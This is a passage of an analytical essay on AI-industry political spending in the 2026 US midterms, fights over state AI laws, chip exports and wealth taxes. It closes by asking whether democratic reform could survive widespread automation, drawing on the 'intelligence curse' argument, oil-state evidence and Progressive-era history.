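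Corporations gave much less than billionaires, $737 million according to Public Citizen's *Corporations Pour Record-Smashing $737 Million Into 2026 Midterms* (2026). A ban like Montana's on corporate spending would not affect most of the billionaires' money.

These figures undermine part of the sceptics' case. Ansolabehere and his co-authors argued that 20 million small donors protected the public, because candidates who could raise money from them didn't depend on anyone rich. They added that interest groups could gain influence if ordinary people gave less. Small donors still give, but since 2010 super PACs have let a few people give as much as millions of small donors combined.

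### Why fortunes may work differently

Musk's $445 million was about 0.05% of his fortune in November 2026. A household worth $200,000 that gave the same share would give $109, close to the average donation in 2000. So perhaps Musk, too, is participating more than investing. But the small share also means that he could spend far more. One per cent of his fortune would be about $8.2 billion, more than the combined $7 billion that congressional candidates raised and outside groups spent in 2026.

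Nobody has observed spending on that scale, and the existing estimates may not apply to it. Studies of advertising mostly cover races in which the two sides spend similar amounts. They can measure the effect of another $100,000, but not what happens when one side has ten times as much money everywhere, or when good candidates decide not to run because they expect to be outspent that heavily.

Very rich people can also influence politicians without spending their money. If every Republican in Congress knows that a billionaire could finance a challenger in the next primary, they may all avoid offending him, including those who have never received a dollar or faced a threat. A comparison of members who did and didn't receive his money would then find no difference. Kalla and Broockman compare concluding from this that his money has no influence to concluding that guns hardly matter in robberies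 by counting only the robberies in which someone fires one.

Large sums also buy things that small ones can't. Musk paid $44 billion for Twitter in 2022, about six times the $7 billion in the 2026 congressional races, and none of it appears in the records of political spending. Krugman argues that Musk bought it for political reasons, and thinks the software magnate Larry Ellison did the same with the television network CBS. In 2024 Musk spent more than $290 million, mostly to help elect Donald Trump. Within weeks of taking office, Trump had given him a leading role in cutting federal agencies, whereas few ordinary donors in Kalla and Broockman's experiment got even half an hour with a chief of staff.

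Spending on this scale is hard to hide, though, and money tends to have the least effect in closely watched contests. Michael Bloomberg, whose fortune was over $50 billion, spent about $1 billion of it seeking the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination and won only American Samoa. The same money would have paid for more than a quarter of all federal lobbying that year.

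## The AI industry's money in American politics since 2023

The AI industry has lobbied and spent on elections within a few years of becoming rich, so we can measure its progress as we would that of the railroads or Standard Oil. The boom began when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), OpenAI and its rival Anthropic are now worth close to $1 trillion each.

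The AI industry's political spending began with small sums for lobbying. OpenAI spent $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Campaign Legal Center dates the industry's heavy political spending to late 2024, when AI companies and executives were among the many donors to Donald Trump's inauguration. The industry's first large campaign network followed in August 2025, 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Standard Oil was 26 years old when it helped pay for McKinley's campaign, though this comparison exaggerates the AI industry's speed because many of its backers had already made fortunes in earlier technology booms.

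### Two networks with AI money

Leading the Future, a political network that began in August 2025, wants light regulation of AI and a single national standard that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Its supporters argue that regulation protects established companies from new ones and helps China. The network copied its methods from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes these methods as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who want regulation and giving money to friends in both parties.

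Public First, which favours stronger safeguards, started some months later to oppose it. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit in this network, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage 2026). Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the gift on elections, but a group that receives millions for other work can spend more of its other money on candidates. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money.

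Opponents such as David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI, have accused Anthropic of wanting rules that would burden its competitors. The makers of straight whiskey had a similar motive for supporting the 1906 food and drug law, which was still mostly a good idea. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to read its proposals carefully, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

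A smaller set of groups, including Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, wants to make taking AI industry money embarrassing for any candidate. Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors fund these groups.

Published totals differ because they count different things. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, by the writer Molly White (2026), gives a combined total for the two industries. Her follow-up, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, attributes $170 million to cryptocurrency, which leaves about $80 million for AI. Sataua's figure for AI super PACs is similar, at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Campaign Legal Center's figure of more than $180 million is higher because it covers everything AI companies and donors gave to super PACs and nonprofits, including money the groups had not spent.

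The side that wants more regulation, which includes Public First, outspent the side that wants less. Gage gives a slightly lower total of $72.3 million, with $44.4 million spent by the side that wants more regulation and $27.9 million by the other. Like the railroad owners Huntington and Scott, people with AI fortunes are spending against each other.

### The contest over Alex Bores

Nearly a third of all this money went into one race, the 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, where the party's nominee is almost certain to win the seat. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, a state assembly member who had co-written the RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most advanced AI systems to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

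Bores lost the House primary in June, after Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million in his favour. Sledge puts the two networks' total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. With other groups' money, outside spending passed $40 million, which made this the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but there is little reason to think its money caused that result. The other side spent nearly twice as much. The winner, Micah Lasher, was a former aide to the retiring congressman, Jerrold Nadler, and also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The district will therefore probably send someone to Congress who agrees with Bores on much of AI policy.

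Leading the Future may have cared more about influencing other politicians than about winning this seat. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan 2026) describes the aim of the industry's spending as blocking state rules and punishing lawmakers who push them. A state legislator considering an AI bill now knows that sponsoring it could bring $8 million in attacks. But Bores's campaign also showed that a sponsor can attract $15 million in support, so it isn't obvious whether the example will deter ambitious legislators or encourage them.

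### The November results

After the primaries, the industry became much more cautious. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general election races, although it had $34 million in the bank. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Observers told him the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

Many of the AI super PACs' advertisements had little to do with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement praised a Utah Democrat for fighting "back against MAGA", Trump's movement, while another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Such advertisements can't change voters' opinions about AI, but they help the candidate, who knows who paid for them.

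The AI industry's largest spending on a competitive November race was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent up to $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1% to 46.7%. The table covers this race and six others in which one of the two networks spent money.

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Winner |
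|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Graham (R) | None | Andrews (D) |
| Montana, 1st district | $590,000 for Flint (R) | None | Forstag (D) |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Buckhout (R), in her primary | None | Davis (D) |
| Florida, 25th district | $260,000 for Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Singer (R) | Moskowitz (D) |
| Alabama, 2nd district | None | $960,000 for Marques (R), in his primary | Figures (D) |
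| Colorado, 8th district | None | $600,000 against Evans (R) | Rutinel (D) |
| Nebraska, Senate | None | About $270,000 for Ricketts (R), in his primary | Ricketts (R) |

Democrats won six of the seven races, whichever network backed them. Most Republicans backed by either network lost. If voters had been punishing candidates for taking money from opponents of regulation, Public First's Republicans should have done better than Leading the Future's. In Florida, the anti-regulation network's candidate was a Democrat, and he may have won because it was a very good year for Democrats.

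Most of the reported losses were also cryptocurrency's. Molly White counted $74.7 million that the AI and cryptocurrency industries spent on the losing side of competitive races. Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC, spent about $64 million of that trying to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate.

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which campaigned against AI money, opposed ten candidates between them in November, and all ten lost. Gage warns that most were Republicans and that the effect of the groups' spending is hard to separate from the Democratic wave. *The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the big technology companies, found that Democrats and their allies criticised the industry in advertisements in 136 federal and governors' races. It found only two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Campaigns test their messages before paying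 to broadcast them, so this is fairly good evidence that attacking the industry was popular.

In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. This is weak evidence that AI decided votes, because people can say the same about many issues at once. Hashim (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI hadn't decided votes except in some local races and ballot measures.

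### The fight over state AI laws

States began to regulate advanced AI before Congress did. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed it. A year later he signed a milder law that requires developers to publish their safety plans and report dangerous incidents. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

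California's law came about 20 months after the bill that Newsom vetoed was introduced, while federal railroad regulation took 32 years. But states also regulated railroads before Congress did, and the Supreme Court's *Wabash* decision then took much of that power from them. AI companies that dislike state laws have asked Congress and the president to limit states' power over AI in a similar way. Their argument is reasonable, since a small company may struggle to follow fifty different laws, but a national law that removed state rules without replacing them would leave most of the risks unregulated.

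In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill of about a thousand pages. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known the ban was in it. Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and Amodei objected to the ban. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The ban passed the House as quiet politics, in Culpepper's sense, and failed within weeks of attracting public attention.

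Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that Republicans were again circulating language to block states from enforcing AI laws, which they hoped to attach to the annual defence bill. That attempt also failed, and on December 11 Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them.

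An executive order doesn't need a vote in Congress, but it can't repeal a state's law. The privacy group EPIC has opposed every federal attempt to override state AI laws since that month, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase them (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). The order may still discourage states from passing new laws, because a lawsuit or a lost grant is expensive even for a state that expects to win in court.

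In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state laws for three years and give the federal government a larger role in overseeing AI. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). The draft was a considerable retreat for the industry's allies, who had first sought ten years of protection and offered nothing in return. By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

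After the midterms, Trahan (2026) argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that her party can't wait until 2028 to act. But Trump will still be president, and any bill must survive his veto, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity*. Hashim's early estimate gave Democrats up to 56 senators and 261 House members. To override a veto with everyone voting, they would need at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican House members. So the industry can still block a law after losing an election badly, as long as it keeps the president's support.

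### Chips, tax breaks and data centres

Congress has voted on very little of the policy that most affects AI companies' profits. Within hours of taking office in January 2025, Trump revoked an order by Joe Biden that had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The Republican platform had promised the repeal in July 2024, before technology companies gave generously to Trump's inauguration, so those donations can't have created the policy.

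Decisions about chip exports show more signs of bargaining. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence to sell China the H20, a chip that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had designed for the Chinese market. It did so even though Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club where a seat reportedly cost $1 million. In July, after Huang had met Trump, the government agreed to allow the sales, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the much more powerful H200, in return for 25% of the revenue.

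Nvidia gained access to a huge market, and Congress dropped a proposal that would have made chipmakers serve American customers first. But Huang also argued that the controls would push China to develop its own chips, and Trump may simply have believed him. The government's share of the revenue also complicates the case, because a president who restricts exports and then sells permission is using his power over a company much as some Gilded Age legislators did. Anthropic, which opposes selling advanced chips to China, lost this argument, so the gain didn't go to the AI industry as a whole.

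The budget law of July 2025 let companies deduct all their spending on domestic research in the year they spend it. Tech Oversight counts this as a prize the big technology companies had sought for years. The deduction was worth a lot to them, but companies in every industry had lobbied for it and received it.

The administration has also tried to speed up the construction of data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on. Trump said communities that reject them would end up "backwards and poor" (TechRadar's *SuperPACs are funneling millions of dollars into pro-AI candidates*). In November voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, almost 20 of them in Ohio. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota. These votes are much clearer evidence of voters' views on AI than the congressional races, because the ballot questions carried no party labels.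 They overstate the opposition somewhat, since people organise such measures where a project is already unpopular.

The votes could be costly for the industry. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. Local governments have leverage because a data centre needs land, electricity and permits in a particular place, so companies need local consent even if they never need local workers.

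### Taxes on very large fortunes

Most of an AI founder's wealth is in shares, and the federal income tax doesn't apply to their gains until the owner sells. Someone whose stake grows from $1 billion to $10 billion may owe nothing on the gain for decades. Senator Elizabeth Warren has campaigned since 2019 for a yearly tax of 2% on fortunes above $50 million, with a higher rate for billionaires. Amodei suggested in 2025 that AI companies might pay the government 3% of the revenue from their models. Neither proposal has become law.

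California's Proposition 40, the one-time tax on billionaires that voters rejected in November, came closest. It would have covered their stakes in companies (Kaplow 2026, *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*). Opponents said it would drive rich people out of the state. This is a stronger objection to a state tax than to a national one, because an American who moves from California to Texas escapes California's future taxes but not federal ones.

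Billionaires spent $378 million to defeat California's proposed wealth tax, nearly five times what all the AI super PACs spent on Congress, according to Hwang (2026), *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*. The health workers' union behind the measure plans to try again in 2028, but voters approved a constitutional ban on such taxes at the same election, which will make this much harder. Legislators first introduced a bill to tax great fortunes in California in 2020, so the reform has already been pending for six years, and its opponents have just delayed it further.

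### Did the money fail?

The table lists the industry's main gains since late 2024, when its heavy spending began.

| Gain | Date | Lag from late 2024 | How long it has lasted | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal of Biden's order on AI safety tests | January 2025 | About 2 months | Nearly two years | Republicans had promised it before the donations |
| Full deduction of research costs | July 2025 | About 8 months | Over a year, with no expiry date | Every industry wanted it and got it |
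| Permission to sell H20 chips to China | July 2025 | About 8 months | Uncertain, since China soon discouraged its companies from buying them | The government demanded part of the revenue |
| Executive order against state AI laws | December 2025 | About 13 months | Nearly a year | The order can't repeal a state law |
| Defeat of Bores | June 2026 | About 19 months | At least one two-year term | The winner also wants AI safety rules |

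On one reading, money stopped helping its donors once voters noticed what it was for. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against the ban on state AI laws after people had heard of it, data centres lost almost everywhere, and Graham's support from AI groups became her opponent's best line of attack. Stan reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. In a contest this visible, an extra dollar can reduce the donor's chance of winning, a possibility the contest model leaves out.

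California is the main difficulty for this reading, because it shows that publicity alone doesn't defeat money. Everybody in the state could see that billionaires were paying for the campaign against a tax on billionaires, and the campaign still won. It did have other advantages, since it is easier to persuade voters to reject a measure than to support a candidate, and the governor was on the billionaires' side.

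Another reading is that election results don't reflect most of the industry's power, which works through fear, lobbying and the government's need for investment. The model for using fear is Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC. It helped defeat Sherrod Brown in 2024, and in July 2025 Congress passed a law on digital currencies that the crypto industry wanted. Eighteen Democratic senators voted for it, some of whom may have had Brown's defeat in mind. But a threat works only while people believe it, and Molly White argues that Fairshake's leverage shrank when Brown won his way back in 2026.

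Politicians' need for investment may give the AI industry more durable influence than its donations do. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1977 that business has a privileged position in any market economy, because politicians depend on companies to invest and voters punish politicians when companies don't. On this account, an industry can get its way without making donations. The Trump administration has bet its economic platform on AI, as Rouhandeh (2026) writes in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*. After the election, technology shares fell on fears that Democrats would slow the building of data centres, according to Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*. Members of Congress who restrict AI may have to explain a falling stock market to people whose pensions are invested in it.

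This second reading fits the table better, since the president or his officials made three of the five decisions without a vote in Congress. But it is too easy to believe, because no evidence could contradict it if defeats at the polls don't count against the industry's power and every friendly policy counts as proof of it. Each gain in the table also has another plausible explanation. The next two years will provide a better test. If Congress passes strict rules that the largest companies oppose, and Trump signs them or Congress overrides his veto, then fear and the need for investment were both less powerful than this reading suggests.

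*AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports heavy spending by both sides in state races. State legislators have written the main AI safety laws so far, and advertising works best in little-known races, so money may have achieved more in these elections than in the congressional races that most trackers cover.

AI money didn't guarantee victory in this election, and the donors disagreed with one another. Because Democrats had an unusually strong year, the results of one election can't isolate the money's effect, and they are little evidence of what the industry could do with more. The $180 million that Campaign Legal Center counted equals about 0.009% of the combined value of OpenAI and Anthropic. If AI and related companies grew to the $30 trillion that Amodei imagines and their backers gave at the same rate, they would give about $2.7 billion, more than a third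 of what candidates for Congress and outside groups raised or spent in 2026.

Growth on that scale would enrich both sides, so it wouldn't necessarily help the opponents of regulation. But much of the money supporting regulation comes from one company, Anthropic, and its staff. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and if its new shareholders objected to funding the campaign for stricter rules, Leading the Future could lose its best-funded opposition without voters having any say.

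## Would the same reforms work if workers were no longer needed?

Most of the Americans who voted against data centres in November 2026 worked for a living, as did those who demanded railroad regulation and an income tax a century earlier. If AI takes away the economic leverage that people get from working, later reformers' votes and protests may achieve less.

### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues, as Kulveit and colleagues do, that governments and companies look after ordinary people largely because they need them. A government builds schools, roads and honest courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax. Software companies offered programmers high salaries and free meals because they couldn't make money without them. If AI did nearly all work, such investments would no longer bring a return, a problem the paper calls the intelligence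 curse.

The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to end up poorer and worse governed than others. Drago and Laine think AI would be worse than oil. Oil runs out, so even a dictator has some reason to develop other industries, and people still have to pump it and run the country. AI keeps improving and could eventually do those jobs too. Some critics reply that people will always want humans in certain jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine accept that parents may still prefer human teachers, but a government that doesn't need educated workers has less reason to pay for schools.

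Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, reaches a similar conclusion from the history of class conflict. He argues that European elites of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries gave up wealth and power because riots and strikes threatened their safety and stopped their factories, and because they benefited from having healthy, educated workers. AI would make strikes harmless and protests easier to suppress. Carvalho cites research on Chinese local governments that bought facial-recognition systems after unrest and quelled it. The rich would then have no selfish reason to support a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, or even to keep public schools and pensions.

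Taxing the rich could also become harder. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today it sells cars, pays wages and spends its profits on food, cooks and gardeners, and the government taxes nearly every step. If the family used the factory to make robots that grew its food and cleaned its house, it would buy and sell very little, leaving few transactions to tax. A tax on the factory itself would still work. Carvalho presents all this as a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome.

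Both arguments treat being needed as the source of people's rights, but the American South fits them poorly. Southern planters badly needed Black workers, yet they enslaved them and, after abolition, used violence and disenfranchising laws against them. In several Gulf monarchies today, foreigners do most of the private-sector work and have few political rights, while citizens, whose labour employers need much less, live well. A ruler who needs people can please them or force them, and the choice depends largely on whether they can leave, organise or vote.

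Being needed is therefore not enough to protect people, and retired people are evidence that it isn't necessary either. Employers don't need them, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions because pensioners vote in large numbers. The best counterargument is that pensioners live in societies supported by workers, who defend pensions because they expect to draw one. There has never been a democracy in which employers didn't need most of the voters.

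### What carried the Progressive reforms

Strikes in the Gilded Age usually failed. Federal troops helped end the railroad strikes of 1877 and the Pullman strike of 1894, and courts turned the Sherman Act against unions. Strikers did better when they controlled something the public couldn't do without and the president didn't side with the owners. In 1902 about 147,000 Pennsylvania coal miners struck for five months. As winter approached, Theodore Roosevelt threatened to have the army run the mines. The owners accepted arbitration, and the miners got a 10% raise and shorter hours.

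The fastest reform of the period also came from a strike threat. In August 1916 the railroad unions were about to stop the country's trains to win an eight-hour day. On August 29 President Woodrow Wilson asked Congress for a law granting it, and he signed it on September 3, the day before the strike was due to start. Unions had been demanding an eight-hour day since the 1860s, but the strike threat produced a law within five days of Wilson's request.

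Farmers had much less economic leverage. The country needed their crops, but millions of scattered farmers could hardly agree to stop selling them. They did have votes, though. In 1900 about 60% of Americans lived in the countryside or very small towns, and a thinly populated farm state had as many senators as New York. The political scientist Elizabeth Sanders argued in *Roots of Reform* (1999) that farmers' representatives supplied much of the congressional support for railroad regulation, antitrust law and the income tax. Middle-class city voters mattered more for food safety laws and election reforms.

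Magazines and newspapers helped turn discontent into votes, particularly in 1906. They were independent partly because advertisers paid to reach large audiences with wages to spend. Advertisers would pay much less to reach people without wages, so automation could weaken the press as well as the unions.

Quarrels within business, such as those among whiskey makers and among the owners of Equitable Life, had little to do with workers, so similar quarrels could continue in a fully automated economy as long as the owners remained numerous and divided. Carvalho expects that citizens may have to rely on rivalry within the elite to get competition policy passed, though he fears that AI will give the elite a common interest.

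| Reform | What did most to carry it | Part played by economic leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Railroad regulation, 1887 and 1906 | Votes of farmers and small shippers; businesses hurt by the railroads' rates | Small |
| Food and drug law, 1906 | The press, women's groups and rival producers | Some, since shoppers could stop buying |
| Ban on corporate donations, 1907 | The press, after a quarrel among insurance owners | Small |
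| Income tax, 1913 | Votes from the South and West | Small for the first rates, large for the wartime rates |
| Direct election of senators, 1913 | Votes of farmers, union members and prohibitionists | Small |
| Settlement of the coal strike, 1902 | The miners' strike | Decisive |
| Eight-hour day on the railroads, 1916 | The threat of a strike | Decisive |
| Women's vote, 1920 | Organised campaigns, and women who could already vote in some states | Some, because of women's work in the war |

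Most of the best-known reforms thus depended mainly on votes. This is encouraging, since people who lose their jobs keep their votes. *What is Work For?* (2026) reports that researchers usually expect people who lose their livelihoods to technology to demand more government spending and support parties that favour redistribution. If AI displaced most workers, the demand for reform could be far stronger than it was in 1906.

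However, the table can't show what votes achieve by themselves, because nearly every voter in the Progressive Era worked or belonged to a family that did. A senator who gave in to farmers may have cared only about the next election, or he may also have worried about what their bankruptcy would do to his state.

### Why rulers shared power

If reform depends mostly on votes, it matters why ordinary people have the vote and whether those reasons will last. In the United States, most white men could vote before there were many factories, so industrialists didn't grant them the vote in exchange for their labour. In Europe, ordinary people had to win the vote from reluctant elites.

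Acemoglu and Robinson attributed Europe's voting reforms to fear of revolution, and Earl Grey, the prime minister behind Britain's Reform Act of 1832, said he wanted to prevent one. von Knebel (2026) reviews the literature in *Tearing at the Seams?* and doubts that fear was the main cause, giving more weight to governments' need for large armies and educated workers. Many European countries extended the vote around the time of major wars, when governments were asking citizens to fight and pay higher taxes. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, made a similar argument on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said countries adopted democracy under competitive pressure, because educated citizens with political power made better soldiers and more productive workers.

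Von Knebel's case against fear is weak. His evidence is that countries where many people own guns are not especially democratic, but a government can also fear riots and mutinies by people without guns. He also concentrates on reforms that leaders started themselves, which leaves out revolutions. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) offer a better test in their study of the Swing Riots of 1830 and 1831, when English farm labourers smashed threshing machines. Aidt and Franck found that places near the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. Most of the rioters had no vote, and they had lost much of their economic leverage to the machines. The riots still seem to have helped the reform pass, although it didn't give the rioters the vote.

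The need for soldiers seems to have mattered most for taxes. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argued in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that countries taxed the rich very heavily mainly when they fought wars with mass armies, and that giving everyone the vote was not enough to produce such taxes. This fits the American record, where the top income tax rate soared only when the country went to war. The United States ended the draft in 1973, and its top rate fell from 70% in 1980 to 28% in 1988. Americans kept the vote after the draft ended, which suggests that a democracy can survive for at least fifty years without needing most people as soldiers. But *Is Your Vote Losing Value?* suggests that the unusually long absence of war between rich countries may be one reason for democracy's recent troubles.

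Automation would therefore threaten some reforms more than others. Disclosure laws, competition policy and a low tax on fortunes could plausibly pass on votes alone. Steep redistribution, the reform that people without wages would need most, has relied more on workers' leverage, which AI would remove.

### How unions influenced earlier machines

Workers also used their leverage to influence how companies introduced new technology. In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that better machines may or may not make most people richer, depending on whether the machines replace workers or make them more useful, and on whether workers can bargain and strike. In the decades after the Second World War, American unions pressed companies to retrain people for new tasks when machines took over their old ones. Acemoglu and Johnson want a similar effort now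 to develop AI that increases what workers can do.

In 1960, shipping companies on the American West Coast wanted to replace gangs of dockworkers with cranes and containers. The dockworkers' union could have closed the ports, but it accepted the machines in return for job guarantees and money for early retirement. The dockworkers were about to lose their leverage, and they used it to get benefits that would last after it was gone.

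Unions can do this only while employers still need their members. Carvalho points out that Acemoglu and Johnson expected AI to lower many people's wages but not to cause mass joblessness. Their remedy is therefore much better suited to a long period in which AI changes jobs than to an economy that has already replaced most workers. *The Intelligence Curse* recommends the same general approach, building technology that keeps ordinary people economically relevant. Companies will resist using such technology if fully automated rivals can undercut them, so governments would probably have to subsidise or require it.

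### What oil states can tell us

Oil states are the closest thing to a test of the intelligence curse, because their governments can fund themselves without taxing much of their citizens' earnings. *The Intelligence Curse* compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea, using figures from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were very poor around 1970, and each was then ruled by one autocrat for decades. Both received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained in severe poverty.

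Oil income evidently doesn't force a ruler to neglect his people. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, is badly wrong about Oman when it says most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Eibl and Hertog think autocrats build welfare states when they fear revolt, and Oman's sultan faced a serious rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler could withdraw such benefits once the danger of revolt passed, and that AI surveillance and armed drones would reduce that danger.

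Many studies have found that dictatorships with more oil are less likely to become democracies. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged these studies in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Countries with oil may differ from others in ways that researchers can't measure, and those differences, rather than oil, may explain why they are less likely to become democracies. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed each country over time, with data going back to 1800, and found no general tendency for resource income to hold back democracy.

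Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data and found that the relationship between oil and democracy depends on the period. Before 1918 no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person a year, in 2007 dollars, and as late as 1949 only four did, so most of those two centuries provide little evidence. From 1940 to 1980, countries above that level became democratic at almost the same rate as others. After 1980, the others became democratic at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries producing at least $500 per person as oil producers, the ratio rose to five to one.

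They also found that Haber and Menaldo had misinterpreted the histories of 53 countries that relied on resources. Most had become more democratic, which the pair took as evidence against a resource curse. But countries without oil had become democratic faster, so the oil states had fallen behind. This reply is convincing for the recent period, but it doesn't establish how much of the gap comes from oil, because many of the largest producers are neighbours in the Middle East and have much else in common.

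Andersen and Ross attribute the change to governments taking oil profits from companies. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then took over the industry, with seizures peaking between 1973 and 1976. This meant rulers could spend the profits on supporters and on keeping taxes low.

Their explanation creates a problem for anyone who wants to tax AI companies heavily. A government that took most of the profits would come to resemble an oil state, with less reason to care what citizens thought. Drago and Laine suggest watching government accounts for signs of this change. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, while oil supplied about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. AI profits now go to private owners, as oil profits did before the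 1970s, but that arrangement was hardly good for democracy either. After Iran nationalised its British-run oil industry in 1951, Britain and the United States helped to overthrow its prime minister.

Paying the money directly to citizens would reduce the problem, because the government would then have to tax them to get it back. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly share of its oil fund's earnings since 1982. The payments are popular, but the governor halved them in 2016, so even this arrangement depends on politics.

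### Countries that were democracies first

*The Intelligence Curse* also cites Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway is the best-known example. It had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each Norwegian.

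This comforts people who expect AI to arrive mainly in the United States and other established democracies. Voters there already have courts, parties and newspapers they can use to claim a share of the money, and a politician who tried to keep it all would lose the next election. Norway's experience is good evidence that a government can get an enormous income from something other than its people's work and still serve them.

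Others find it much less reassuring, because Norway never stopped needing its people. About 70% of its government's revenue comes from sources other than oil, most Norwegian adults work, and the country still conscripts soldiers. Full automation would reduce the need for people much further. The comparison also includes only a few established democracies, and some had unusually good institutions. Venezuela doesn't contradict Masi and Ricciuti, since it became a democracy in 1958, decades after it began producing oil. But it lost that democracy in this century, which shows that forty years of elections may not be enough to protect one.

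The United States, like Norway, has long-established elections. But Norway decided who would own its oil before anyone had made a fortune from it, while AI owners in the United States already spend heavily on politics. Norway's example is therefore most useful as advice about when to set ownership rules.

### Would people let it happen?

Citizens of oil states had little warning as those states developed, but people are already arguing about AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for treating the public as onlookers. He says the feedback loops in that paper all make matters worse, while real societies also produce opposition that slows or reverses a trend. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Many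 of the people AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers. He also expects the effects to differ between countries, with Europe's welfare states perhaps absorbing the shock better than the United States.

This is a fair criticism of any forecast in which people lose everything without a fight. The best reply is that people can resist and still fail. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and Jedlička concedes that such revolts often had little direct effect. But governments that relied on human soldiers always had to consider that they might refuse to fire. Kulveit and colleagues assume that automated security forces would remove that risk. Jedlička's argument is therefore strongest for the years before such forces exist, when opposition could still change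 the outcome.

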